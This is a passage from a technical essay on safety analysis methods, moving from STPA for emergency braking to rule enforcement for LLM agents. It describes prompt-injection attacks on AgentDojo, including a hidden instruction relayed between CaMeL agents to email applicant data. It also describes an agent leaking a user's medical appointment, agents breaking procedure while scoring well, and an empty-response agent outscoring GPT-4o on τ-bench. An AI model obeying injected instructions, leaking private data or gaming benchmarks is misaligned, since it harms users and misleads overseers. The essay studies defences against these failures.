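| Too late | It gives the command after the gap has become shorter than $d$ | 1 | It must brake before the gap reaches $d$ |
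| Stopped too soon | It releases the brakes while the car is still heading for the obstacle | 1 | It must not release them until the car has stopped or the obstacle has gone |
| Applied too long | It keeps braking after the obstacle has gone | 2 | It must release the brakes once the road is clear |

The line about force is a variant of "given", and the last two lines together form the fourth type. When a command includes a quantity, Leveson and Thomas have analysts check whether it could be too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

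Each entry has to describe the true state of the road. "Brakes when it mistakes a shadow for a car" is a poor entry because it mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause and leaves out the others. Analysts also may not delete the first line just because the driver can still brake, since STPA assumes the worst case, such as a driver who is looking at a phone.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That seems right, since a command is either given or not, and if given it has a start and perhaps a duration. But the claim covers only the types. Analysts still have to come up with the contexts, so a steel plate lying on the road or a low bridge after a dip will appear in the table only if one of them thinks of it.

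### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain what could cause each unsafe action and how a correct command could fail to take effect. An unsafe action can have four kinds of cause: a physical failure of the controller, a flaw in its algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or a wrong process model. A correct command may never reach the brakes because of a wiring error, for example, or the brakes may respond too slowly.

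Leveson and Thomas work through the last of these for an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes. The plane has landed, but the controller gives no brake command because its process model represents the plane as already stopped. This happens because the anti-skid function can briefly stop the wheels, and the wheel sensors then correctly report a speed of zero. Once engineers know this, they could make the controller wait for a longer period of zero speed, or add a sensor that measures movement some other way.

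In 2019, Sharma, Flores and colleagues took this step further for emergency braking in a highly automated car. They turned the causes into technical requirements and compared these with an existing vehicle design to find what it lacked.

### The same brake in other methods

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes of each node, such as pressure or flow. It then combines every attribute with a set of guide words, which are short prompts for imagining a departure from the intended design. With "apply the brakes" as the node, the guide words produce deviations like these:

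| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The brakes do not engage |
| Less | The brakes engage too weakly |
| More | The brakes engage so hard that the car skids |
| Part of | Only the brakes on one side engage |
| As well as | The brakes engage and the engine keeps pushing |
| Other than | The car sounds a warning and does not brake |
| Early, late | The brakes engage at the wrong moment |

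Much of this overlaps with the STPA row, but HAZOP examines deviations from an intended design, so it can miss mistakes in the design itself.

Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to an emergency braking system that issues warnings and brakes partially or fully. FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) traces how ordinary variation in several activities can combine into an accident. Sun and Li evaluated the methods with a model from technology-acceptance research, which studies whether people will find a tool useful and practicable. This evaluation is useful to an engineering manager choosing a method, but it does not measure how many real hazards each method overlooks. Measuring that would require an independent list of the hazards.

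The STPA part of the comparison was also somewhat incomplete. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces its row for the braking command, which lists four unsafe actions, one of each type. One is that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard, with no context given. One of the two hazards is an inadequate sensor signal, which is a cause rather than a hazard by Leveson and Thomas's criteria. Qi and colleagues add that the comparison left out the steps for causal scenarios and safety requirements. Any judgment of STPA based on this example therefore partly reflects how incompletely the method was applied.

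Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some of these evaluations the analysts did not know an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good test because the analysis can be checked against a real accident. But Leveson created the method, and the handbook does not give the individual results.

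Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure to combinations of causes. STPA covered more of the software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Zhong (2026), in *Research on Functional Safety Design for Passenger Vehicles Based on STPA*, argues for STPA on the grounds that FMEA and fault trees handle interactions between a car's systems poorly.

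### Replacing the controller with a trained network

If a neural network takes over some of the work, the losses, the hazards and the whole row for the braking command can stay the same, because they describe what happens on the road, not how the controller works. Problems first arise in the loss scenarios.

How hard the system is to analyse depends on what the network does. If it only turns camera images into a list of objects, and ordinary code decides when to brake, analysts can still read part of the process model. They can see from a log that the list contained no pedestrian while one was crossing. But they can't find a specific false inference for an engineer to correct, as they could with the wheel-speed reading. If a single network turns sensor readings directly into brake commands, there may be no list of objects either. Its internal state consists of numbers, none of which anyone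 has defined as "pedestrian ahead".

Tools for explaining networks can help locate the layers or pixels that contributed most to a wrong output. This is useful for debugging, but a finding such as "the third layer contributed most" is not yet a loss scenario, because it gives no reason to expect the same failure with a different pedestrian in different light.

Two early attempts to extend the older methods dealt with this by analysing more things. In the first, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP for systems with learned components. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock, and analysed the vehicle at three levels: the system, the development of the network, and the network's interior.

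At the system level, the method works much like ordinary HAZOP. For the camera's data flow, combining "no" with "action" means that the vehicle receives nothing to act on and drifts with the current. One countermeasure is a second guidance system that uses sound.

For development, the nodes are tasks such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. Old guide words take on new meanings. "Less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. Five guide words are new: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). For example, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy, and the remedy is to check the labels. Qi and colleagues call such results latent hazards because a wrong label harms nobody until a vehicle acts on what the network learned from it.

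The entries for the network's internals are much less specific. Qi and colleagues trace wrong outputs to "imprecise extracting" of image features, which they attribute to too few layers, and they recommend adding more. That advice could apply to almost any network, whereas a team can act immediately on the entry about labels. Qi and colleagues also concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective, and the probabilities they use to link causes across levels are only illustrative.

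### DeepSTPA

A year later, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveys earlier uses of STPA on systems with learned components. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 144 papers, of which 31 applied STPA to such systems. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common application. In 17 of the 31, researchers had modified STPA or combined it with another method, often to cover security or privacy. Twenty-nine modelled only the system in operation, and the other two also included its development. None analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

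The survey motivated DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure in two ways. It adds loops for the stages of the machine-learning lifecycle (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment), so that developers appear as controllers too. It also divides the network into layers and treats what passes between them as control actions.

The case study is an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error in a simulator. Developers write a reward function that scores the results. For each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$, the network estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate:

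$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The study gives five unsafe control actions as examples:

1. A developer designs an incomplete reward function.
2. A developer chooses wrong training settings.
3. The braking component does not provide the correct signal.
4. A layer that scans the image uses too large a window, or moves it in too large steps, and so extracts too little information.
5. The estimated value of an action differs from its true value.

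Ordinary STPA finds the third item. The first two are a real gain, and the first is probably the most useful in the study. If the reward penalises only collisions, training may produce a system that brakes for shadows. An analyst can catch this before training by comparing the reward function with the list of hazards and seeing that the reward omits Hazard 2. Including developers in the control structure also lets the analyst write proper entries with contexts, such as "the developer releases the network when nobody has tested it at night".

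The last two are less convincing. Neither states a context, although Leveson and Thomas require one for every unsafe control action. A window that is too large for the task is a design fault whatever the driving conditions, and a gap between estimated and true values is more or less what it means for such a network to be wrong. The study's suggested causes for this gap include poor generalisation and inefficient use of training samples, and its remedies include more varied training data and additional reward signals. The remedies are sensible in any project of this kind, but neither they nor the causes identify a situation on the road in which this brake will fail.

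Qi and colleagues then rated STPA and DeepSTPA on six attributes adapted from Sun and Li's comparison. They judged that STPA identified hazards and causes "partially" and that DeepSTPA did so "comprehensively" but took more time and was more difficult. They give no counts to support these ratings. They also say the result is unsurprising, because a larger control structure contains more actions to examine. The study shows that DeepSTPA produces more entries, but not that engineers who use it build brakes that fail less often.

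Some later work analyzes the system without looking inside the network. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, starts from losses and derives constraints for a language model that answers questions about military planning orders. He names unpredictable components and opaque software among the reasons new approaches are needed. The 2026 adaptation of KAOS by Bennaceur and colleagues searches simulated scenarios for violations. Such a search could show that the brake misses pedestrians at dusk in rain. That finding would be enough to restrict the brake's use or add a sensor, even if nobody knew why it missed them.

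### What analysts can list for a trained brake

The second of the six assumptions was that analysts know the domain well enough to list what can go wrong. For the trained brake, they can write much of this list. The controller has one output, a braking force over time, so a handful of error types covers every way it can be wrong. Analysts can also list development mistakes, because the development steps are known, and situations that are difficult for any camera, like fog or low sun.

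Analysts cannot list the inputs on which this particular network will fail. In the aquaplaning example, the list was complete only if nothing else could stop the wheels from turning, and an expert on landing gear can defend that claim with physics. The corresponding claim for the brake would be "if a pedestrian is in view, well lit and not hidden by anything, the network detects them". Nobody can derive this from knowledge of roads or pedestrians alone, because it also depends on what the network learned in training. With a conventional controller, an engineer could at least read the code to see which conditions the decision depends on.

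A second analyst with wide general knowledge helps only with risks that are already documented. In their 2023 experiments on emergency braking, Qi, Zhao and colleagues found ChatGPT too unreliable to do STPA alone, although repeated exchanges between ChatGPT and human experts might do better than the experts alone. They expected such a model to help with documented risks that the analysts have overlooked. The failures of a newly trained network are not documented until somebody tests it.

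Since the causes can't be identified, the protection has to work without that information. A separate check can compare the network's command with the constraints in the row, but it can enforce "must not brake when the road ahead is clear" only if it can determine independently whether the road is clear. A check that uses the same camera and network will fail in the same cases. A radar that measures the gap directly is more useful because it can be right when the camera is wrong.

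Such a check is feasible for the brake because its task is narrow and the radar only has to confirm a distance. A mail agent like Ines's selects recipients and attachments and writes whole paragraphs of text. Software can compare a recipient with a list, but there is no similarly simple way to check whether a paragraph reveals something confidential.

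## A calendar assistant: from possible losses to rules on tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to work out which information must not reach whom, and turns the answers into rules that software outside the model can check at each tool call. The approach relies on tracking where the information in an email came from, because software can do that but cannot reliably tell whether the email gives away a secret.

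The example agent resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools. `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to one address. A user enters an appointment for noon the next day to treat a sexually transmitted disease, but already has a work meeting with Bob at that time. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the move and mentions the appointment, even though nobody has attacked the agent and every tool has worked as intended.

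### From stakeholders to specifications

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones. For each, the analyst lists what they value and inverts it into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely communication, so another is that they hear of a change too late. The analyst then asks which behaviour of the system could lead to each loss, decides which losses are important enough to address, and writes requirements:

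- **REQ1:** Notification emails contain only the event's time, location, title and description. Private information, such as a personal reason for the change, stays out unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

A program cannot check REQ1 in this form, because it would have to recognise a personal reason when it saw one. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine both requirements into specifications:

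- **SPEC1:** The details of an event are private to people who do not attend it. Information derived from other information inherits privacy constraints that are at least as strict. No `send_email` call may contain data private to its recipient. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels.
- **SPEC2:** One `send_email` to every attendee directly follows each `update_event`.

SPEC1 checks whether the recipient is on the attendee list rather than whether the information is sensitive, so ordinary code can do the check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an email assistant with a similar rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients, but checking that rule requires a judge that reads the text, and the judge can be wrong. Under SPEC1, nobody has to know that the appointment is embarrassing. Its details are kept from Bob because he isn't invited, just as the details of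 a dentist's appointment would be.

### Four tiers and three labels

Each rule also needs a consequence. Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers of consequences, which apply to both the order of tool calls and the movement of data.

| Tier | What the enforcement point does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses automatically | Private data going into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires certain calls | One email per attendee after each update |
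| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Private information in an email |

The mustlist contains duties to act, while the other three tiers contain permissions. Users should get a prompt only when a decision could lead to a loss, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

Developers can choose how strict to be. One conservative option in the paper is to block `send_email` after any call to `list_events`, so that no event details can reach an email. This would make the mustlist impossible to satisfy, because `list_events` is the agent's only tool for reading the calendar, and after using it to check for a conflict, the agent could no longer tell anyone how it had resolved the conflict. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or allowing only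 emails that use an approved template.

To apply such rules, the enforcement point has to know what kind of data it is looking at. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that includes only optional hints about each tool. Doshi and colleagues want to make three labels compulsory:

- **Capability:** whether the tool can read, write, do both, or execute code.
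- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Trust:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted.

Each label is a key-value pair, and the value can indicate uncertainty. The enforcement point could block data tagged "private" from reaching any tool that writes externally, and ask the user about a field whose personal-data tag is "unsure".

A tag with only the values "private" and "public" is too coarse for SPEC1. The details of Bob's meeting are private to most of the company but not to Bob, so a rule that keeps all private data out of emails would also block his notice. The tag has to list the permitted readers. The proposed format allows this, since developers can add any key, but somebody still has to supply correct values. For tools from an open market, the paper suggests trusted vendors or certification. *APPA* (2026), another system for controlling agents' data,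 gives results from unlabelled tools the value "Unknown", so that a missing label is at least not treated as harmless.

### An illustration: the missing table and an obstacle tree

Doshi and colleagues' adaptation goes from losses to requirements without building a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions. The analysis below illustrates what these steps and an obstacle analysis could add, and is not part of their work.

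In the control structure, the user is above the agent. The agent sends commands to the calendar through `update_event` and messages to the attendees through `send_email`, and it gets feedback from the calendar through `list_events`. It gets no feedback from the attendees, because none of the three tools reads mail. Doshi and colleagues say such an agent may negotiate over email, but this one could propose a new time and never see the reply.

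Three hazards cover the losses and a further danger that the paper mentions, that the agent might move or delete an important event:

- Hazard 1: Someone can read details of an event to which they are not invited.
- Hazard 2: An attendee has the wrong time or place for an event.
- Hazard 3: An event is missing from the calendar, or is at a time when it cannot or should not take place.

A single call has no duration, so the last row of the table treats a series of calls as one action. The numbers refer to the hazards.

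| Type | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves two events in conflict when the user has to attend both (3) | It sends an attendee no notice when an event has moved (2) |
| Given | It moves an event that has a fixed date, such as a court hearing (3) | It sends details of an event to someone who is not invited (1), or announces a move when the calendar has rejected the update (2) |
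| Too early or too late | It moves a meeting when an attendee is already on the way (2) | It sends the notice when the old starting time has passed (2) |
| Stopped too soon | It moves only some dates when a whole series has to move (3) | It stops when only some of the attendees have had a notice (2) |

REQ1 and REQ2 are about emails, so they don't limit `update_event`. The first column suggests a further permission: the agent may change the time of events that the user organises, and must ask before it changes any other event. The rejected update shows a flaw in SPEC2, which makes the email depend on the call rather than on its result. An agent that obeyed it would tell everyone about a move that never happened. SPEC2 should require the email only once the calendar has confirmed the change.

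The obstacle analysis starts from the goal that attendees are told of changes. For every event $e$ and person $p$,

$$\mathit{Changed}(e) \land \mathit{Attends}(p, e) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le d}\, \mathit{Informed}(p, e)$$

where $d$ is short enough for $p$ to react. To be informed by email, the attendee needs a notice that somebody sends, that the enforcement point lets through, that goes to the right address, that gives the right time, and that the attendee reads soon enough. Denying each condition gives an obstacle:

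- Another person changes the event, and nobody sends a notice because REQ2 covers only the agent's own updates.
- The enforcement point blocks the notice because it classifies the text as private.
- The calendar has an old address for the attendee.
- The notice gives the time in the wrong time zone.
- The attendee does not open the email until the meeting is over.

The second obstacle is a conflict between the two specifications, since enforcing SPEC1 can defeat the goal behind SPEC2. It doesn't appear in the table because the agent has done nothing unsafe. Analysts using STPA would find it only later, when they ask why a correct command might have no effect. No rule on tool calls can remove the last obstacle, which defeats an environment assumption about the attendee. The user could instead get a list of people who have not yet accepted the new time.

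The tree, however, contains nothing about moving a court hearing. Moving it does not violate the goal, because everyone involved could be informed of the change. The table includes it because it covers each action the agent can take.

### A notice that has to follow

SPEC2 fails as soon as a meeting has two attendees to notify. If Bob and Carla both attend, the agent calls `update_event`, then `send_email` for Bob, then `send_email` for Carla. Only Bob's email directly follows the update. With $\bigcirc$ for "in the next step", SPEC2 says

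$$\mathit{Update}(e) \land \mathit{Attends}(p, e) \Rightarrow \bigcirc\, \mathit{Mail}(p, e)$$

Each step is one call with one address, so this cannot hold for two people. The mustlist version omits "directly" and can be satisfied. SPEC2 also has "every event attendee" where REQ2 has "all other", so the user would get a notice too. An enforcement point would apply these slips literally, even though a human reader would hardly notice them.

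Once the wording is corrected, the rule still has to be enforced. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which rule out a bad event, from liveness properties, which require a good one. A run violates a safety property at a definite point, and no later action can repair the violation. "Bob never receives details of the appointment" is a property of this kind. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines a liveness property as one for which any finite sequence of actions can still be extended into a valid one. "Every attendee eventually gets a notice" fits this definition because the agent could still send the notice, however long it has waited.

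An enforcement point that can only allow or refuse calls can guarantee only safety properties. Ray proves this for checks that run before irreversible actions, and gives a counterexample much like SPEC2, the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If the check allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the check cannot reverse the payment. If the check refuses, it may have blocked an agent that would have sent the confirmation. The same argument applies to a calendar change and its notices. Refusing all other calls until the notices have gone out would not help, since the agent can stop.

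As with "answer every client eventually" in Ines's case, adding a deadline makes the rule usable as a failure condition and technically turns it into a safety property. But the rule is then broken by the passing of time, which no enforcement point can block.

A stronger enforcement point could hold back a call and release it later. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress, replace and insert actions and can therefore enforce some liveness properties. *Kairos* (2026) brings this approach to AI agents by applying file changes to a copy first and holding outgoing requests at the boundary. The calendar's enforcement point could hold an update until the agent had written a notice to every attendee, then release the update and notices together. If the agent never wrote the notices, the conflict would remain, but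 no attendee would have the wrong time.

If the agent has to submit a plan first, software can also check that every path through it contains the required emails, as *Soteria* (2026) does for other follow-up actions. A simpler solution is to replace the two tools with one that changes the event and emails every attendee a fixed template. Ordinary code is then responsible for notifying attendees, and the template has no space for a personal reason. The agent loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for using it, but this seems a good trade for routine changes.

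Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much reminders and refusals help agents in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their agents worked through projects, such as a procurement plan, in which steps had prerequisites and the user could cancel some steps midway. The language model Qwen3-235B, without reasoning at each turn, had a strict success rate of 38% with only the conversation to go by. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%. The rate was 84% when software reminded the agent at each turn what the state of the project implied, and 98% when the software also refused wrong steps.

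Some of the remaining failures were omissions. Zhang and colleagues also found that even a trivial program that carried out every request scored 100% behind a check that had the correct project plan, because the program never left out a step.

### When every label spreads

SPEC1 relies on information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, works out labels for whatever a program produces from that data, and checks the labels before the information leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses confidentiality labels, which can list the people who may read the data, and integrity labels, which mark the data as trusted or untrusted.

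When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, so for lists of readers the join is the intersection. For the appointment and the meeting with Bob, this gives

$$\{\text{user}\} \sqcup \{\text{user}, \text{Bob}\} = \{\text{user}\} \cap \{\text{user}, \text{Bob}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

Anything in a language model's context may influence what it writes, so the cautious rule gives the model's output the join of all the labels in that context. After `list_events`, the context contains the whole calendar. If a single event is private to the user, the rule labels everything the model then writes as private too. The enforcement point would block every email to anyone else, including "our meeting is now at three".

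The agent chose three o'clock because the user was busy at noon, so by SPEC1's wording the new time is derived from private information, even though this sentence seems harmless and free of anything from the appointment. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak. Their system, Fides, guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which restricts the direct movement of data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. They argue that a stricter guarantee would in effect ban calls that write public data after any call that might read secrets. A scheduling agent could not work under such a ban, because free time always depends on private events.

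Fides limits the spread of labels by keeping restricted data out of the model's context:

1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its content.
3. If the model needs something worked out from the content, it can ask a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
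4. The model can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label. A policy can be more lenient about a yes-or-no answer, which carries only one bit.

For the calendar, such a system could hide the appointment's title and description and show the agent only that noon to one is taken. The agent could then write to Bob without ever having the word "treatment" in its context. Costa and colleagues did not test this use, because they created variables only for untrusted data and used the policy checks to protect confidentiality.

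Dividing the work among several agents also slows the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks, without any language model, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share fell when they used more agents and when they confined sensitive tools to a few of them. More agents also meant more connections to monitor, and in some layouts the number of connections grew with the square of the number of agents. Labels kept spreading even when every agent could communicate directly with the ones it depended on. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. In the calendar example, the user would do this by confirming that Bob may have the new time.

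*Sightline* (2026) addresses the problem by estimating which inputs actually flowed into a tool call and keeping only their labels. In a test with 34 calls that carried out an attack, a policy using these labels let none through. But the method kept the labels of only "almost all" attack inputs, so its guarantee is weaker than the cautious rule's.

### What the Alloy check proved

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its search tool checks all possible runs up to a set size. Their model includes execution steps, tool functions and labeled messages. Without the rules, the search quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found no leaks but still found useful runs, such as one in which the agent reschedules an event and emails the participants.

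This shows that the rules block leaks in every run of the model up to the bound, and that they still allow useful work. The search would miss a leak that takes more steps than the bound allows. The check also assumes that the labels in the model are correct, so if a real calendar tool tagged the treatment appointment "public", the proof would offer no protection. SPEC2 requires the emails to go out in every run, but the search shows only that they go out in at least one.

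Doshi and colleagues used no real calendar or language model. They leave for later the policy engine that would intercept tool calls, a way to write and maintain labels, and an evaluation with real tools, including how many prompts users would see.

### Measured security and lost utility

Other researchers have built such enforcement and tested it, mostly on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. Its attacks are indirect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in data the agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger.

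Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With policy checks, they counted none against any of the agents they tested, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The cost was in the tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Agent (% of tasks completed) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
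| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row gives the results when labels spread through the whole context. Travel tasks avoided the loss because many of them use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted data. Fides recovered part of the loss on other tasks but did worse on travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

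The zero depends on Costa and colleagues' decision to label a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. These labels give a clean test of the enforcement, but a company labelling its own data does not know in advance where an attacker will write.

CaMeL, a similar system, has one language model write a program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. A second model processes the data without access to tools, and an execution layer tracks where values come from and checks policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems like Fides and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30% on *AgentDojo*.

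*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it separately. These runs had no security policies on data, so the figures measure only how well CaMeL protects the agents' plans.

Despite the 0.2% attack success rate, an attacker could still target a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. Two CaMeL agents correctly treated the instruction as data, but one of them pasted it into a request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by passing instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced the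 attack success rate to 0.0%. This lowered utility, though only modestly for the strongest models. A calendar agent that delegated email to a separate mail agent would need the same separation.

Figures from August 2026 show that information-flow checks can still sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) plans all its tool calls before it sees the data they return. Using the small model gpt-5.4-nano, it completed 53.0% of *AgentDojo*'s tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. Over 949 attack runs, the checks lowered the attackers' success rate from 0.4% to 0.0%, a difference of four attacks. Planning first had already prevented nearly all the damage that this benchmark can measure. The checks stopped about 53% of all trials, typically because an untrusted value was about to be passed to a tool that required a trusted one.

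Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons undervalue the checks, because in practice an agent without them has to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore count the tasks an agent completes without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, the same agent with information-flow checks 35.5%, and Fides 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Measuring how often an agent needs approval seems more useful for someone deciding which calls need confirmation, although it assumes that the person giving approval always decides correctly.

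All these security figures concern attackers, but the calendar agent faced none. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the recipients may read it or the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. The second condition lets users share confidential data on purpose. But the user typed in the appointment, so if the rest of the calendar is also trusted, this policy would let the email about the treatment go to Bob. Costa and colleagues write that disclosures in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", but that assumption fails when a model misjudges what to mention. Kolluri and colleagues concede that information-flow control cannot replace human approval for errors of this kind. SPEC1 has no exception for trusted contexts and would stop the email about the treatment. However, it would also stop the email that Bob needs unless something keeps the appointment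 out of the model's context.

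## An airline service agent: does the model keep the rules it is given?

The calendar rules took decisions away from the model. A simpler option is to write the rules into its prompt and rely on it to follow them. This makes the first of the six assumptions, that a component will meet a requirement it receives. τ-bench (2024) and its successor, τ²-bench (2025), measure how often this works. In both benchmarks, an agent serves the customers of a simulated company, and a second language model plays the customer.

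In the airline version, the agent books, changes and cancels flights under a written policy. A customer may cancel, for example, if the booking was made less than a day ago, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is business class or insured. Customers can add checked bags but not remove them, and the number of passengers on a booking cannot be changed.

The airline's tools do not enforce this policy. The cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids that. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of failures by an agent using the small model gpt-4o-mini were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

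The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database and what the agent told the customer with a reference solution. An agent can therefore break rules along the way and still get full marks. It can also score well by doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. This is presumably because the right answer in many tasks is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

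### From a sentence to a formula

*Soteria* translates the airline policy into 24 logical formulas. One of the simplest comes from the rule that the agent must read a reservation before cancelling it. No program can tell whether a model has read something, so "read" becomes a call to the lookup tool, and "before" becomes a comparison of positions in the log of calls. The formula also has to state something that a human reader would take for granted, that both calls concern the same reservation:

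$$\forall c_1 : \mathit{Cancel}(x).\ \exists c_2 : \mathit{Lookup}(x').\ c_2 \prec c_1 \land x = x'$$

For every call $c_1$ that cancels a reservation $x$, there must be an earlier call $c_2$ ($c_2 \prec c_1$) that looked up the same reservation $x'$ ($x = x'$).

Suppose a customer has two bookings, RES123 and RES456, and the agent makes these calls:

1. `get_reservation_details(RES123)`
2. `cancel_reservation(RES123)`

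The only cancellation is call 2, so $x$ is RES123. Call 1 is an earlier lookup, and its $x'$ is also RES123. The formula is true, so the enforcement point allows the cancellation.

Now suppose the agent looks up the wrong booking first:

1. `get_reservation_details(RES456)`
2. `cancel_reservation(RES123)`

Here $x$ is again RES123. The only candidate for $c_2$ is call 1, which came earlier, but its $x'$ is RES456, so the formula is false. Soteria's monitor adds each proposed call to a copy of the log and evaluates the formulas before the call takes effect, so it blocks call 2 and returns the reason. The agent can then look up RES123 and try again.

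The enforcement point can realise this requirement, but the formula only ensures that a lookup happened. The first sequence would satisfy it even if the customer had already flown the outbound leg. Soteria covers this case with another formula, which also uses the result $r_2$ of the earlier call:

$$\forall c_1 : \mathit{Cancel}(x).\ \exists c_2 : \mathit{NoFlown}(x').\ c_2 \prec c_1 \land x = x' \land r_2 = \mathit{true}$$

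With both formulas in force, the monitor also blocks the first sequence until the agent calls the tool that checks for flown segments and receives the answer "true".

### Which rules models break

A language model drafted Soteria's formulas, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, leave both the extraction of rules and the search for violations to a model. Their tool, AgentPex, has GPT-5 mini read the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and list only rules that the text states explicitly. It sorts them into four kinds:

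- **Output rules** cover what the agent tells the customer, such as a ban on subjective comments.
- **Transition rules** cover the order and combination of steps.
- **Forbidden edges** are pairs of tool calls that may not follow each other.
- **Argument rules** cover the values that the agent passes to tools.

For the airline, the first two lists contained 68 and 36 rules. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. It then scores every run from 0 to 100 against the rules, the predicted plan and the predicted final state.

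Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs from the airline, retail and telecom versions of τ²-bench. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all old models now.

| Average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rules | 63.6 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Transition rules | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| Arguments supported by the conversation | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.1 |

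The models rarely invented the values they passed to tools. They were much worse at following procedure, even when the outcome was right. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

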